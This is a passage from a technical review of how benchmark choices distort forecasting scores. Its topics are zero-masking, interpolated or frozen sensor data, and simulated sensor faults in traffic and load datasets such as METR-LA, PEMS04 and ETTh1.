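*STGAtt* justifies excluding zero-flow targets by noting that zero flow often means a road closure or a system error, which could skew the results. Excluding the target is reasonable after a system error, because the true flow is unknown. But during a closure, zero is the correct value, so a forecast of heavy traffic is a mistake that should count.

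Suppose a lane closes for an hour while the forecaster keeps predicting 60 vehicles every five minutes, and its MAE for the rest of the day is 18 vehicles. Including the closure raises the day's MAE to 19.75. Masking the closure's zero counts leaves it at 18, which hides the failure.

Masking zeros raises the reported error when the zeros are real, as on empty roads at night, because it removes easy targets. If 2% of all targets are true zeros that the forecaster misses by one vehicle, and its MAE on the rest is 18, counting the zeros lowers the MAE to 17.66. Two papers could therefore report MAEs 0.34 apart for identical forecasts if only one of them masked the zeros.

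Masking can also favour forecasts that are too high. On a quiet road, a detector might count no vehicles in half of the periods and two in the other half, in no predictable order. A forecaster that always predicts two would have a masked MAE of zero but predict twice the actual traffic. According to Shao, Wang and colleagues, most studies also use masked MAE for training, so a network can learn this bias and then get a good score for it.

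When true zeros are very common, including them in the average error can hide large errors on the other values. In the shipping data of *Vessel Traffic Flow Prediction on Sparse Data via Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2026), more than 70% of the values are zero. The models with the lowest overall MAE had much larger errors in periods when ships arrived, so the paper also reports the error on non-zero targets alone. Road studies could do the same for flow, as long as they first remove the zeros that stand for missing readings.

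Whether a zero should be treated as missing depends on what zero means in each dataset. *Sequential auditing of connected forecast errors under partial observations* (2026) treats zero speeds in METR-LA as missing but keeps zero counts as valid targets in a bus dataset from Montevideo. The functions in Torch Spatiotemporal's *PyTorch metrics* accept a separate mask, so true zeros can still count toward the score. This doesn't yet help with METR-LA, because Torch Spatiotemporal's mask for that dataset marks every zero as missing. To distinguish stopped traffic from lost data, the mask would have to come from the detector's own status records.

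### Targets filled in by a rule

Masking zeros doesn't catch gaps that have already been filled, such as those in PEMS04 and PEMS08. The data provider had interpolated most of the gaps in PEMS-BAY, according to *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (2022).

Suppose a detector counts 100 vehicles, loses the next 11 readings and then counts 148. Linear interpolation fills the gap with 104, 108, 112 and so on. Once the input window contains a few of these values, a forecaster can extend the line to predict every remaining filled target exactly. It can also predict the real reading of 148, because the interpolation used that reading to set the slope. A live system couldn't do this, since it wouldn't have the 148 until the gap was over.

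Other rules for filling gaps leave different patterns in the data. If an energy company estimates a household's missing readings by copying the previous week's, a model that forecasts by repeating the previous week will appear perfect on those readings, even if the household was on holiday and its actual use was different.

A very simple forecaster's accuracy is a clue to how easy a dataset is to predict. *ST-GFM* includes one that repeats the last observed reading, along with a retrained STAEformer, a transformer for traffic. At 15 minutes ahead on PEMS-BAY, repeating the last reading had an MAE of 1.301 miles an hour, and STAEformer had an MAE of 1.26, only 3% lower. On METR-LA, repetition had an MAE of 3.557 and STAEformer 2.55, which is 28% lower. Either filled-in speeds or steadier traffic could explain why repetition works so well on PEMS-BAY.

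Filling missing inputs is less of a problem for scoring than filling missing targets. *Sequential auditing* fills METR-LA's missing inputs from earlier readings but never uses a filled value as a target. It averages the speeds by hour and accepts an hour only if at least nine of its twelve readings are valid.

### Frozen sensors

If 5% of sensors are frozen at a non-zero value and a forecaster predicts them without error, a reported MAE of 3.0 means the error on the working sensors is 3.0 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.16. With 10% frozen it would be 3.33, and with 20% it would be 3.75. Masking zeros doesn't remove the readings of a detector stuck at 64 miles an hour. In load data, zero can be a true value, so even a dead meter's zeros may be included in the score.

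Even when every sensor works, a low average error can hide large errors if most test readings are easy to predict. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three foundation models on sensors in METR-LA and PEMS-BAY that often record congestion. The MAE one hour ahead was as low as 3 miles an hour overall, but it reached 11 when traffic was changing between free flow and congestion. The average hid these errors because most readings came from free-flowing traffic. Frozen sensors would add more readings that are easy to predict.

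If every model predicts the frozen sensors perfectly, all scores fall by the same 5% and the ranking stays the same. But a coupled model may use the neighbours of a frozen sensor, which still record changes in traffic, and so predict a change that the frozen sensor doesn't show. Suppose 5% of sensors are frozen and two models have these errors:

| Model | MAE on working sensors | MAE on frozen sensors | Reported MAE |
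|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.16 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Coupled | 3.05 | 4 | 3.10 |

The coupled model has the worse published score, even though it is more accurate on the working sensors and its forecasts for the frozen ones may be closer to the true speeds.

### Choosing a model on faulty validation data

Researchers use the validation error to decide when to stop training and which version of a network to keep. Faults in the validation data can therefore lead them to choose a worse network, even if the test data are clean.

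For example, the true load on the feeder from the previous section is spread evenly between 80 and 120 kW on winter evenings. On clean data, a forecast of 100 kW has an MSE of 133 and a forecast of 80 kW has an MSE of 533. If 20% of the validation targets are false zeros, the MSEs rise to 2,107 and 1,707, so the worse forecast scores better.

Cheng and colleagues tested model selection on the Electricity dataset, with 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They added faults to the training and validation parts and trained a forecaster on absolute error. The table compares the test MAE of its best epoch with that of the epoch chosen on the faulty validation data:

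| Faults | Best epoch | Chosen epoch | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% constant | 0.217 | 0.238 | 10% |
| 30% constant | 0.222 | 0.252 | 14% |
| 20% missing | 0.234 | 0.247 | 6% |
| 30% missing | 0.240 | 0.251 | 5% |
| 20% Gaussian | 0.205 | 0.218 | 6% |
| 30% Gaussian | 0.203 | 0.221 | 9% |

The experiment has no clean validation set for comparison. Even an epoch chosen with clean validation data may not be the best one for the test data, because the two sets cover different periods. The validation faults may therefore account for only part of the 5% to 14% increases.

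### How these distortions compare with the gaps between models

Leading models' scores are often very close. For one-hour-ahead forecasts on METR-LA, *ST-GFM* lists an MAE of 3.08 for TITAN, 3.098 for its own model and 3.19 for T-Graphormer. On PEMS04, *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (2026) lists 18.23 for PDFormer, 18.73 for TESTAM and 18.89 for its own model, SAGT-F, each averaged over three training runs.

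The formula at the start of this section shows when faulty targets could hide the true order of two models. The model with the higher reported MAE is actually better on sound targets if its extra error on the faulty targets is larger than the reported gap divided by s. The table assumes that 5% of targets are faulty:

| Dataset | Models, better score first | Gap in MAE | Extra error needed on faulty targets |
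|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | TITAN, ST-GFM | 0.018 | 0.4 miles an hour |
| METR-LA | ST-GFM, T-Graphormer | 0.092 | 1.8 miles an hour |
| METR-LA | ST-GFM, STAEformer (retrained) | 0.112 | 2.2 miles an hour |
| METR-LA | ST-GFM, DCRNN | 0.502 | 10 miles an hour |
| PEMS04 | TESTAM, SAGT-F | 0.16 | 3.2 vehicles |
| PEMS04 | PDFormer, TESTAM | 0.50 | 10 vehicles |

The 5% is an assumption, because the released files don't mark frozen or filled readings. In the example with frozen sensors, the coupled model's extra error on those sensors was 4 miles an hour, enough to reverse the order in any of the first three rows. The order of TITAN and ST-GFM is uncertain even without faults, since the 95% interval for ST-GFM over five training runs is ±0.017. Faulty targets probably don't change DCRNN's place well behind the newer models. PDFormer would also keep its lead over TESTAM unless the two models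 differed greatly in how they handle faulty targets.

The same model's error can differ between papers by more than all but the widest of these gaps. STAEformer's published MAE on METR-LA is 3.34, but the retrained version in *ST-GFM* reached 3.21, a difference seven times the gap between the top two models. *ST-GFM* lists preprocessing (including the mask), software versions and chance variation between runs as possible causes.

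A model's rank can even differ between papers. *STKAN* (2026) reports an MAE of 18.19 for STAEformer on PEMS04, slightly lower than PDFormer's 18.23 in the comparison above. But in that comparison, STAEformer ranked behind SAGT-F, so its error was above 18.89.

Older papers disagree much more. Shao, Wang and colleagues collected published scores for Graph WaveNet on PEMS04 from studies that used 12 readings to predict the next 12. The MAEs ranged from 19.36 to 28.15, and their own run achieved 18.80. They attribute such differences to normalisation, training settings such as masked or unmasked MAE, and details of the metric code. They don't measure each factor's contribution, so the range can't be attributed to masking alone. They also tuned every model until it did at least as well as in its original paper, which other studies may not have done for their baselines.

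Whether a new method appears to work can depend on which baseline score it is compared with. *MORA* (2026) proposes a way to correct a finished forecast, which lowered iTransformer's MSE on PEMS08, 96 steps ahead, from 0.292 to 0.221. But iTransformer's published MSE was already 0.221 without the correction. Across all 96 comparisons in *MORA*, however, using published scores for six baselines reduced the average improvement only from 28.9% to 28.1%.

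These disagreements are a good reason to retrain all models under the same rules, so that they all have the same false targets and exclusions. In *ST-GFM*, doing this cut the new model's lead over STAEformer on METR-LA from 7.2% to 3.5% one hour ahead and removed it at 15 minutes. Masking is also clearly better than scoring speeds against false zeros. But shared rules can't correct a ranking if the models behave differently on frozen or filled targets, as in the example of the independent and coupled models.

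### What a reader can check

Readers can check the metric code for a threshold or "null value" that excludes targets from the score, then count how many targets it removes. The share should be near 8% on METR-LA, if the test part resembles the whole file, and close to zero on PEMS-BAY. For flow data, readers can also check the time of day of the excluded zeros, because a zero at 3 a.m. is more likely to be a true reading than a zero at 8 a.m.

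A simple forecast that uses no neural network can show whether papers score accuracy differently. *ST-GFM* includes one that predicts each sensor's average for the same time of the week. Its MAE on METR-LA was 4.19, close to the 4.16 published for a similar forecast in the DCRNN paper, which suggests that the two papers score forecasts similarly. An MAE near 8 or 9 would suggest that missing readings had been scored as zeros.

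Anyone with the data and the forecasts can also search the test targets for values that repeat for hours and for long, perfectly straight lines. In vehicle counts, fractions are another sign of interpolation, because a line between two whole numbers usually passes through fractions. Removing these targets and recalculating the scores shows whether the models' ranking depends on them. This will also remove some genuine readings, especially on roads with steady traffic, so the new scores are not necessarily correct.

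These checks can't detect a steady miscount, and a forecasting model can learn to predict the miscounted values well. Detecting one takes an independent measurement, such as one from a second detector or an area's master meter.

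## How much worse do forecasts get when sensors fail after training?

Researchers simulate sensor faults because the true values are missing when real sensors fail. They take records that they treat as sound, corrupt only the input window, and compare the forecast with the reading that followed. The degradation ratio is the error with faulty inputs divided by the clean error (the error on the untouched windows), so a ratio of 2 means the fault doubled the error. Three studies from 2026 tested trained models this way and reported ratios from about 1, meaning no added error, to more than 2,000. Much of that spread comes from which faults the researchers chose to simulate.

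### Eight faults in SensorFault-Bench

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduced SensorFault-Bench, which uses four datasets of hourly readings: air quality in Beijing, one turbine of a wind farm, the ETTh1 transformer data and the 862-sensor Traffic set. Every forecaster gets the last 96 hours of readings. It predicts one quantity for the next six hours on the Beijing and wind turbine data, and every channel for the next 96 hours on ETTh1 and Traffic.

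| Fault | What happens to the input window | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A fixed amount is added to every reading | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Readings shrink towards the training mean | A quarter of their distance from it |
| Noise | Random errors appear in every reading | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | One reading jumps | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Half the window runs too slowly | 5 times too slow |
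| Time compression | Half the window runs too fast, then repeats the last value | 10 times too fast |
| Stuck sensor | A channel repeats its last valid reading | Nearly the whole window |
| Missing data | All channels stop together and repeat their last readings | Half the window |

The feeder from the first section had a standard deviation of 20 kW. On that feeder, the strongest drift would add 15 kW to every reading, and the strongest spike would add 150 kW to one reading. For each test window, Windmann and colleagues draw a severity at random between zero and the strongest setting. Higher severity affects more channels, up to half of them, but missing data always affects all channels.

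The reported figure is the largest of eight ratios, one for each fault. Each ratio is the mean squared error over 10,000 windows with that fault, divided by the MSE on clean data. An average over the eight faults could hide a serious weakness to one of them. On the Traffic dataset, the foundation model Chronos-2 and the transformer PatchTST have almost the same average ratio (1.29 and 1.30), but their worst ratios are 1.91 and 1.68.

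The other forecasters in the comparison are the linear model DLinear, a GRU, the convolutional network ModernTCN, TSMixer, which is built from simple layers that mix time steps and channels, and a "seasonal naive" forecast that repeats the previous day on these two datasets:

| Forecaster | ETTh1, clean MSE | Worst ratio | MSE under worst fault | Traffic, clean MSE | Worst ratio | MSE under worst fault |
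|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.431 | 1.31 | 0.566 | 0.453 | 1.68 | 0.759 |
| DLinear | 0.438 | 1.25 | 0.548 | 0.684 | 1.18 | 0.806 |
| ModernTCN | 0.462 | 1.22 | 0.562 | 0.575 | 1.27 | 0.728 |
| TSMixer | 0.475 | 1.17 | 0.555 | 0.631 | 1.29 | 0.814 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 1.45 | 0.718 | 0.602 | 1.91 | 1.150 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.634 | 1.29 | 0.817 | 1.270 | 1.21 | 1.537 |
| GRU | 0.664 | 1.06 | 0.707 | 0.726 | 1.28 | 0.932 |

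PatchTST has the lowest clean error on Traffic but the second-largest ratio, behind Chronos-2. Its error under its worst fault is still the second lowest of the seven models, 4% above ModernTCN's. When Windmann and colleagues drew mild faults more often than severe ones, PatchTST also had the lowest error under faults, at 0.624 compared with 0.666 for ModernTCN.

A stuck sensor is the worst fault for Chronos-2 on Traffic, raising the overall error ratio to 1.91. Severity averages one half, so this fault affects about a quarter of the sensors in a typical window. If forecasts for the other sensors stayed the same, the error on the stuck ones must have grown more than fourfold. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2, which wasn't trained on this dataset, can't distinguish a frozen reading from a quiet period. They gave none of the models a mask marking missing readings, so the results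 don't show how accurate the forecasts would be with one. A mask would help less with a stuck sensor, because its values look plausible and a separate check would have to flag them first.

On the air-quality and turbine data, Chronos-2 had the second-lowest ratio, but its clean error was no better than repeating the last reading. Noise did the most damage to most of the models on both datasets, while gaps and stuck sensors did more harm on ETTh1 and Traffic. An extra test on ETTh1 suggests that which fault does the most damage depends on what the models are predicting. When they predicted only the oil temperature instead of all seven channels, the worst fault for forecasts 96 hours ahead changed from a gap or a stuck sensor to noise or attenuation for all seven models.

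### The same model can be robust or fragile

Windmann and colleagues repeated the training twice with different random seeds. Most of the ratios hardly changed, but PatchTST's worst ratio on the air-quality data was 1.38 in the first run, 3.46 in the second and 1.35 in the third. Its MSE on clean data stayed between 0.330 and 0.338.

They then looked at 14 versions of PatchTST from the second run, which had different settings, such as network width and learning rate, but all had a validation error within 3% of the best. Four of them, all wide networks with a high learning rate, were very sensitive to a single spike and had an average ratio of 2.39. The other ten averaged 1.33. The version with the lowest validation error, which is the one usually chosen, was the most fragile of all. The version with the next-lowest error, only 0.7% higher, had a ratio of 1.33.

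This is stronger evidence against relying on clean error than any comparison between architectures, because these networks have the same architecture and practically equal clean errors. A ratio measured on one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to the ratio for another of the same type.

### How a ratio can flatter an inaccurate model

The degradation ratio can be written as:

ratio = 1 + (error added by the fault ÷ clean error)

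The ratio of a model's error with faulty sensors to its error on clean data is smaller when the clean error is large. On Traffic, the worst fault adds similar amounts to the MSE of the seasonal naive forecast (0.27) and PatchTST (0.31). But their clean errors are 1.27 and 0.45, so the ratios are 1.21 and 1.68. Anyone who chose by the ratio would pick the naive forecast, whose error is twice PatchTST's with the fault and 2.8 times PatchTST's without it.

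The same thing happens when one task is easier than another. Attenuation is the fault that most harms DLinear's six-hour-ahead forecasts on ETTh1, whether the model predicts all seven channels or only the oil temperature. For all seven channels, the fault raises the MSE from 0.261 to 0.333, a ratio of 1.27. For the oil temperature alone, it raises the MSE from 0.018 to 0.112, a ratio of 6.19. The fault adds 0.07 to the MSE in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Oil temperature changes slowly and is easy to predict a few hours ahead, so the clean error is small and almost any fault produces a large ratio.

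In the extreme case, a model that always predicts the training mean has a ratio of exactly 1, because no fault can change its forecast.

Ratios based on squared errors look larger than ratios based on absolute errors, even if the forecasts are equally bad. For example, a ratio of 1.91 in mean squared error (MSE) is only 1.38 in root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the readings.

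### Seven remedies

Windmann and colleagues applied seven remedies to the five architectures that they trained themselves and compared each result with the same architecture without the remedy:

- Adversarial training searches at each step for a small change to the input that raises the error as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed input.
- Randomised training adds random noise to the inputs.
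- Fault augmentation trains on simulated faults. These differ from the eight in the test and include growing drift, wrong scaling, clipped peaks and bursts of packet loss.
- An ensemble combines the forecasts of several networks.
- RevIN, short for reversible instance normalisation, rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation, and reverses the scaling in the forecast.
- Adaptive robust loss adjusts during training how heavily large errors count.
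- Randomised smoothing leaves the trained network alone and combines its forecasts for several noisy copies of the same window.

The table shows how much each remedy changed the worst ratio, averaged over the architectures. It gives the lowest and highest results where the three training runs differed. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Remedy | Air quality | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
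| Adversarial training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Randomised training | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Ensemble | −0.42 to +0.09 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.02 |
| RevIN | +0.04 to +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.14 | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.27 to +0.29 |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.03 to +0.36 | +0.02 to +0.14 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 |
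| Randomised smoothing | −0.04 to 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Adversarial and randomised training make the network less sensitive to small changes scattered over the window. This prepares it well for noise, the main problem in the air-quality and turbine data, but poorly for flat lines, which cause most of the added error on Traffic. Fault augmentation helps with flat lines, probably because its packet-loss bursts also leave flat stretches in the training windows.

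Fault augmentation brings mostly tiny gains on load and traffic data. The five architectures have an average worst ratio of 1.34 on Traffic, so a reduction of 0.04 hardly matters. PatchTST is an exception, as fault augmentation lowered its ratio on Traffic by between 0.09 and 0.24 and left its clean error practically unchanged. In two of the three runs, its MSE under the worst fault fell to about 0.68, lower than ModernTCN's.

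Ensembles come closest to working everywhere if the aim is to lower the error rather than the ratio. They reduced the average clean error on every dataset in every run, and the average error under the worst fault in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and run. However, the operator has to train and run several networks. The comparison did not include RobustTSF, which deals with faults in the training data.

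### Why RevIN raises the ratio

RevIN is popular because the level of a series often changes between training and use. Suppose a feeder gains customers and its load rises by 20 kW, which raises the mean of each window by 20 kW. RevIN subtracts that mean, so the network receives the same input as before. RevIN then adds the mean back to the network's output, which correctly raises the forecast by 20 kW.

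If the meter reads 20 kW too high, the forecast is also 20 kW too high. A network that instead scales its inputs with the training mean would receive an unusually high input and might pull its forecast back towards the normal level.

A stuck sensor is worse. If its reading stays at 40 kW for the whole window, the window's mean is 40 kW and its standard deviation is nearly zero. RevIN multiplies the network's output by this standard deviation before adding the mean, so the forecast is 40 kW regardless of what the network calculates from the other channels.

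On Traffic, RevIN lowered the average clean MSE by 0.05 to 0.06 but raised the average MSE under the worst fault by 0.07 to 0.11. The ratio exaggerates this harm because it also rises when the clean error falls. When the faults were mostly mild, RevIN left the absolute error about the same on Traffic and slightly lowered it on ETTh1. Windmann and colleagues consider the distorted window statistics a likely cause of the harm but did not test this separately. They left PatchTST out of the RevIN test because it already normalises each window this way, which may be one reason for its large ratio on Traffic.

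### TS-Fault and its extreme ratios

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on the four ETT files, the 321-client Electricity set and a weather dataset. Each model received 336 readings and predicted the next 96. The faults come in four modes:

1. Shock: a brief spike, burst or shift appears in the readings and then moves or stretches in time.
2. Dependency fracture: several channels react to a shared event, but with the wrong delay, strength or sign.
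3. Regime change with gaps: the trend, level, cycle and volatility of the series change partway through the window, and blocks of readings go missing around the change.
4. Cascading failure: one channel becomes biased, saturated, coarsely rounded or stuck, and its error spreads with a delay to other channels, which then start to lose readings.

Zhao and colleagues classify shocks and fractures as observation faults, because the underlying process stays the same, and regime changes and cascades as mechanism faults. They use a score to place each fault in the part of the window that probably matters most, for example because it contains a peak or a change in trend, or because hiding it changes a reference model's forecast. They use five levels of severity, with 20 windows for each combination of dataset, mode and level.

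These are the median increases in MSE for ten of the models:

| Forecaster | Clean MSE | Shock | Fracture | Regime change | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 6% | 0% | 15,300% | 465% |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 8% | 1% | 87,200% | 10,200% |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 11% | 2% | 38,000% | 3,400% |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 13% | 1% | 37,300% | 2,900% |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 7% | 1% | 25,400% | 1,800% |
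| Chronos | 0.613 | 3% | 0% | 69,000% | 5,800% |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0% | 0% | 26% | 23% |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| TCN | 0.874 | 0% | 0% | 900% | 57% |
| Repeating the last reading | 1.238 | 0% | 0% | 27,400% | 2,100% |

Observation faults raised the error of each of the 21 models by at most 18%, but a regime change raised most models' error more than a hundredfold. Averaged over all four modes and the six datasets, error grew by a factor of 1.07 for the LSTM, 1.14 for the GRU and 7.9 for TCN, a convolutional network. For the other 18 models, the factor ranged from 23 to 555, and it was highest for the three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai.

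The forecast that repeats the last reading gives an idea of how large the faults are, because any error in that reading goes straight into the forecast. Its MSE rose by 128 on average over the four modes. Shocks and fractures hardly affected it, so regime changes and cascades must have added about 257 on average. The clean scores suggest that the errors are in normalised units. If so, the last reading was typically about 16 standard deviations from its true value under those two modes.

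On the example feeder, that would be an error of 320 kW, although the load never exceeded 90 kW. A simple check for impossible values would reject such a reading before it reached the forecasting model. The same calculation gives an error of nearly 5 standard deviations even at the mildest of the five levels.

### Scored on a future that the model had no reason to expect

In all four modes, Zhao and colleagues compare the forecast with the original, undisturbed future. This is right for a broken sensor, since the true load doesn't change when a meter fails. It is hard to justify for a regime change, which they describe as a change in the process that generates the data, such as a power grid entering emergency operation.

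Suppose the grid operator switches 20 more houses onto a feeder that supplies 50, and its load rises from 80 to 112 kW. A good forecasting model adjusts to the new level and predicts about 112 kW for the next hour. TS-Fault would compare that forecast with 80 kW, the load if the houses had not been added, so the accurate model would get a large error and a model that gives little weight to recent readings would get a small one. For lasting disturbances, the tests of Co-TSFA in an earlier section instead counted the disturbed value as correct.

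Always predicting the training mean would be useless as a forecast, but it would do very well on this benchmark. Its ratio would be 1, and its MSE would be close to 1 with or without faults, provided the test period resembles the training period. That is a lower average error on the faulty data than 19 of the 21 models had, all except the LSTM and the GRU.

The LSTM forecasts poorly on clean data from the Electricity set, the dataset most relevant to load forecasting. The published ratios imply a clean MSE of about 0.64 for the LSTM and 0.10 for TimesFM. An energy company that chose the LSTM because its ratio on that dataset is 1.2, compared with 2,090 for TimesFM, would accept about six times the squared error whenever its data is clean.

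Zhao and colleagues think that the LSTM and the GRU smooth out the fault as they update their running summary. A simpler explanation may be that the forecast can't leave a certain range, however extreme the input, because both networks keep the values in that summary between −1 and 1. This limit is useful when a meter reports 370 kW by mistake, but it could also stop the network from predicting a record peak in a cold spell.

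The cascade mode is easier to defend because it starts with ordinary sensor faults, such as a stuck or biased reading. But the fault also shifts the states of the downstream channels, and a real shift in those states would again change their future values.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy and robustness are negatively related, with a rank correlation of −0.54, where −1 would mean a completely reversed order and 0 no relationship. But they rank robustness by the median percentage increase in error, which puts accurate models at a disadvantage for the reason given above. Ranking the 21 models by their average error on the faulty data instead gives a correlation with clean accuracy of about 0.05. On this benchmark, then, a model's clean error is almost no use for predicting how its error under faults will compare with that of other models.

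How well the ranking on clean data holds up under faults depends on the fault mechanism. Within the shock and fracture modes, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.95, so the clean ranking remained a very good guide.

### Dead detectors in PEMS04 and PEMS08

Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, studied one fault, the complete loss of some detectors. They trained four models on full data to predict the next hour's flow, speed and occupancy from the past hour. Two are graph networks, DCRNN and the newer D2STGNN, which learns how the connections between sensors change over time. The others are Trafformer, a transformer, and Mamba4Traffic, a state-space model, which updates a running summary somewhat like a recurrent network. Some of the same researchers developed Mamba4Traffic.

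After training, Hamad and colleagues picked a share of the detectors at random and replaced their entire input with zeros for the whole test period. They repeated this with three random selections. The table shows the MAE, averaged over the three quantities and expressed in standard deviations:

| Dataset | Model | All working | 10% dead | 30% dead | 50% dead | Weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
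| PEMS04 | D2STGNN | 0.159 | 0.666 | 2.177 | 3.078 | 4.84 |
| PEMS04 | Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | 0.320 | 0.637 | 0.949 | 1.97 |
| PEMS04 | DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.766 | 1.107 | 1.91 |
| PEMS04 | Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.680 | 0.951 | 1.78 |
| PEMS08 | D2STGNN | 0.158 | 0.391 | 0.706 | 0.921 | 2.40 |
| PEMS08 | Mamba4Traffic | 0.164 | 0.316 | 0.638 | 0.960 | 2.03 |
| PEMS08 | DCRNN | 0.229 | 0.433 | 0.785 | 1.051 | 1.91 |
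| PEMS08 | Trafformer | 0.259 | 0.394 | 0.533 | 0.642 | 1.48 |

The ratio in the last column is a weighted average over eight shares of dead detectors, from 0% to 35% in steps of five points. For a share ρ, the weight is proportional to:

e^(−20ρ²)

The case with no dead detectors gets 23% of the total weight, the case with 10% dead gets 19% and the case with 35% dead gets 2%. The weighted average share of dead detectors is just under 11%. Trafformer's ratio of 1.78 therefore describes a network with roughly one in ten detectors dead, and its ratio at exactly 10% is almost the same, 1.80. With 30% dead, Trafformer's ratio is 3.0 and D2STGNN's is 13.7.

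Hamad and colleagues chose these weights because a US federal rule requires real-time traffic information to be available at least 90% of the time. Californian detectors fall far short of that, with nearly half of those in the Bay Area out of operation in 2025. An operator would leave a detector that has been broken for years out of the model, so the relevant figure is the share of detectors that fail after training. If that share approaches 50%, the weighted ratio is a poor guide to the error to expect.

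Trafformer has the lowest ratio on both datasets, partly because it starts with the highest error. On PEMS04, Mamba4Traffic has a lower MAE than Trafformer at every share up to 50%. On PEMS08, Trafformer has the lower MAE from 20% onward.

### What the zeros do

The substitute value is a raw zero, which is extreme for speed. PEMS04 speeds have a mean of 63.4 miles an hour and a standard deviation of 8.25, so a zero becomes −7.7 after normalising. On PEMS08 it becomes −9.7. The lowest speed in either dataset is 3 miles an hour, so the networks were never trained on a speed of zero. For flow and occupancy, a zero is only 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, and empty roads at night produce values close to zero.

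Two of the models, Mamba4Traffic and DCRNN, accordingly degrade most on speed in PEMS04. Mamba4Traffic's weighted ratio is 2.86 for speed, 1.57 for flow and 1.31 for occupancy. The experiment therefore partly measures how the models respond to an impossible number. Filling the gaps with the mean or the last reading might have done less harm, but Hamad and colleagues leave these options for further study.

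Their score averages the error over all detectors, including the dead ones, whose later readings are available only because the failure is simulated. With every detector dead, Mamba4Traffic has an MAE of 1.721 on PEMS04. If 10% of the detectors had this error and the other 90% kept the clean error of 0.167, the average would be 0.322, close to the measured 0.320. The increase in error could therefore come almost entirely from the dead detectors. The same calculation for D2STGNN gives 0.553, well below the measured 0.666, so the zeros probably also worsened forecasts for working detectors.

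D2STGNN's results also differ greatly between the two datasets. With 10% of detectors dead, its MAE on PEMS04 rises from 0.43 five minutes ahead to 1.10 an hour ahead, but on PEMS08 it falls slightly, from 0.41 to 0.37. Hamad and colleagues tested only one trained network per model and dataset, varying only which detectors were dead. Since PatchTST's result jumped from 1.38 to 3.46 between training runs, D2STGNN's 4.84 quite possibly reflects one unlucky training run rather than the model's design.

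They also estimate when each model stops being usable, which they define as an average error above 10% of the mean. On PEMS04, D2STGNN and Trafformer reach this limit with about 4% of detectors dead, DCRNN with 6% and Mamba4Traffic with 11%. On PEMS08, the limits range from 9% for DCRNN to 16% for Mamba4Traffic.

These limits are more generous than they seem, because Hamad and colleagues average the thresholds for flow, speed and occupancy. Speed varies little around a high mean, so 10% of its mean equals 0.77 standard deviations on PEMS04, while the occupancy threshold is only 0.11. The published figures imply that all four models' errors exceed the occupancy threshold even when every detector works.

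### Where the studies agree and differ

In all three studies, the model with the lowest clean error can lose its lead when the inputs are faulty. How much this matters depends on how often faults occur. If a share p of the input windows is faulty, the average error is:

(1 − p) × clean error + p × error with faults

On Traffic, PatchTST's MSE is 0.122 lower than ModernTCN's on clean data and 0.031 higher under the worst fault, so PatchTST is the better choice unless more than about 80% of the windows contain that fault. On PEMS04, D2STGNN's MAE is only 0.008 lower than Mamba4Traffic's on clean data but 0.346 higher with 10% of detectors dead, so Mamba4Traffic is the better choice if that many are dead more than about 2% of the time.

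SensorFault-Bench and TS-Fault share a dataset, ETTh1, and several types of forecaster. Both use the MSE over the next 96 hours:

| Forecaster | SensorFault-Bench, worst of eight faults | TS-Fault, average of four modes |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| DLinear | 1.25 | 150 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.29 | 231 |
| PatchTST | 1.31 | 190 |
| Chronos-2 or Chronos | 1.45 | 371 |

The models rank in nearly the same order on SensorFault-Bench and TS-Fault, with the GRU first and the foundation model last, but most of the error ratios differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The strongest drift in SensorFault-Bench is 0.75 standard deviations, while the mechanism faults in TS-Fault move readings by an average of 16 standard deviations. A claim like "PatchTST's error grows 190-fold when sensors fail" can't be interpreted without the size of the fault.

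The GRU doesn't rank first on every dataset either. On Traffic, its ratio of 1.28 ranks in the middle, and its error under the worst fault is the highest of the five trained networks. Transformers vary too. Trafformer had the lowest ratios in the study by Hamad and colleagues, while PatchTST had one of the highest on Traffic. But the two models faced different faults. The missing-data fault that hurt PatchTST most stops every channel at once and leaves no working neighbours to help, whereas many remain when 10% of the detectors are dead.

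Foundation models do badly in both studies that include them. But Windmann and colleagues tested only one, neither study trained these models on the data it used, and the very large ratios in TS-Fault come from the two modes with a doubtful target.

### What recorded outages would add

All the faults in these studies are simulated. The researchers can therefore vary the severity and know the true future values, but they have to decide how large the faults are, how long they last and which sensors fail together. Windmann and colleagues state that their settings are not estimates of how often faults occur in the field, and that a low ratio doesn't show that a model is safe. Zhao and colleagues leave tests on real incidents to later work.

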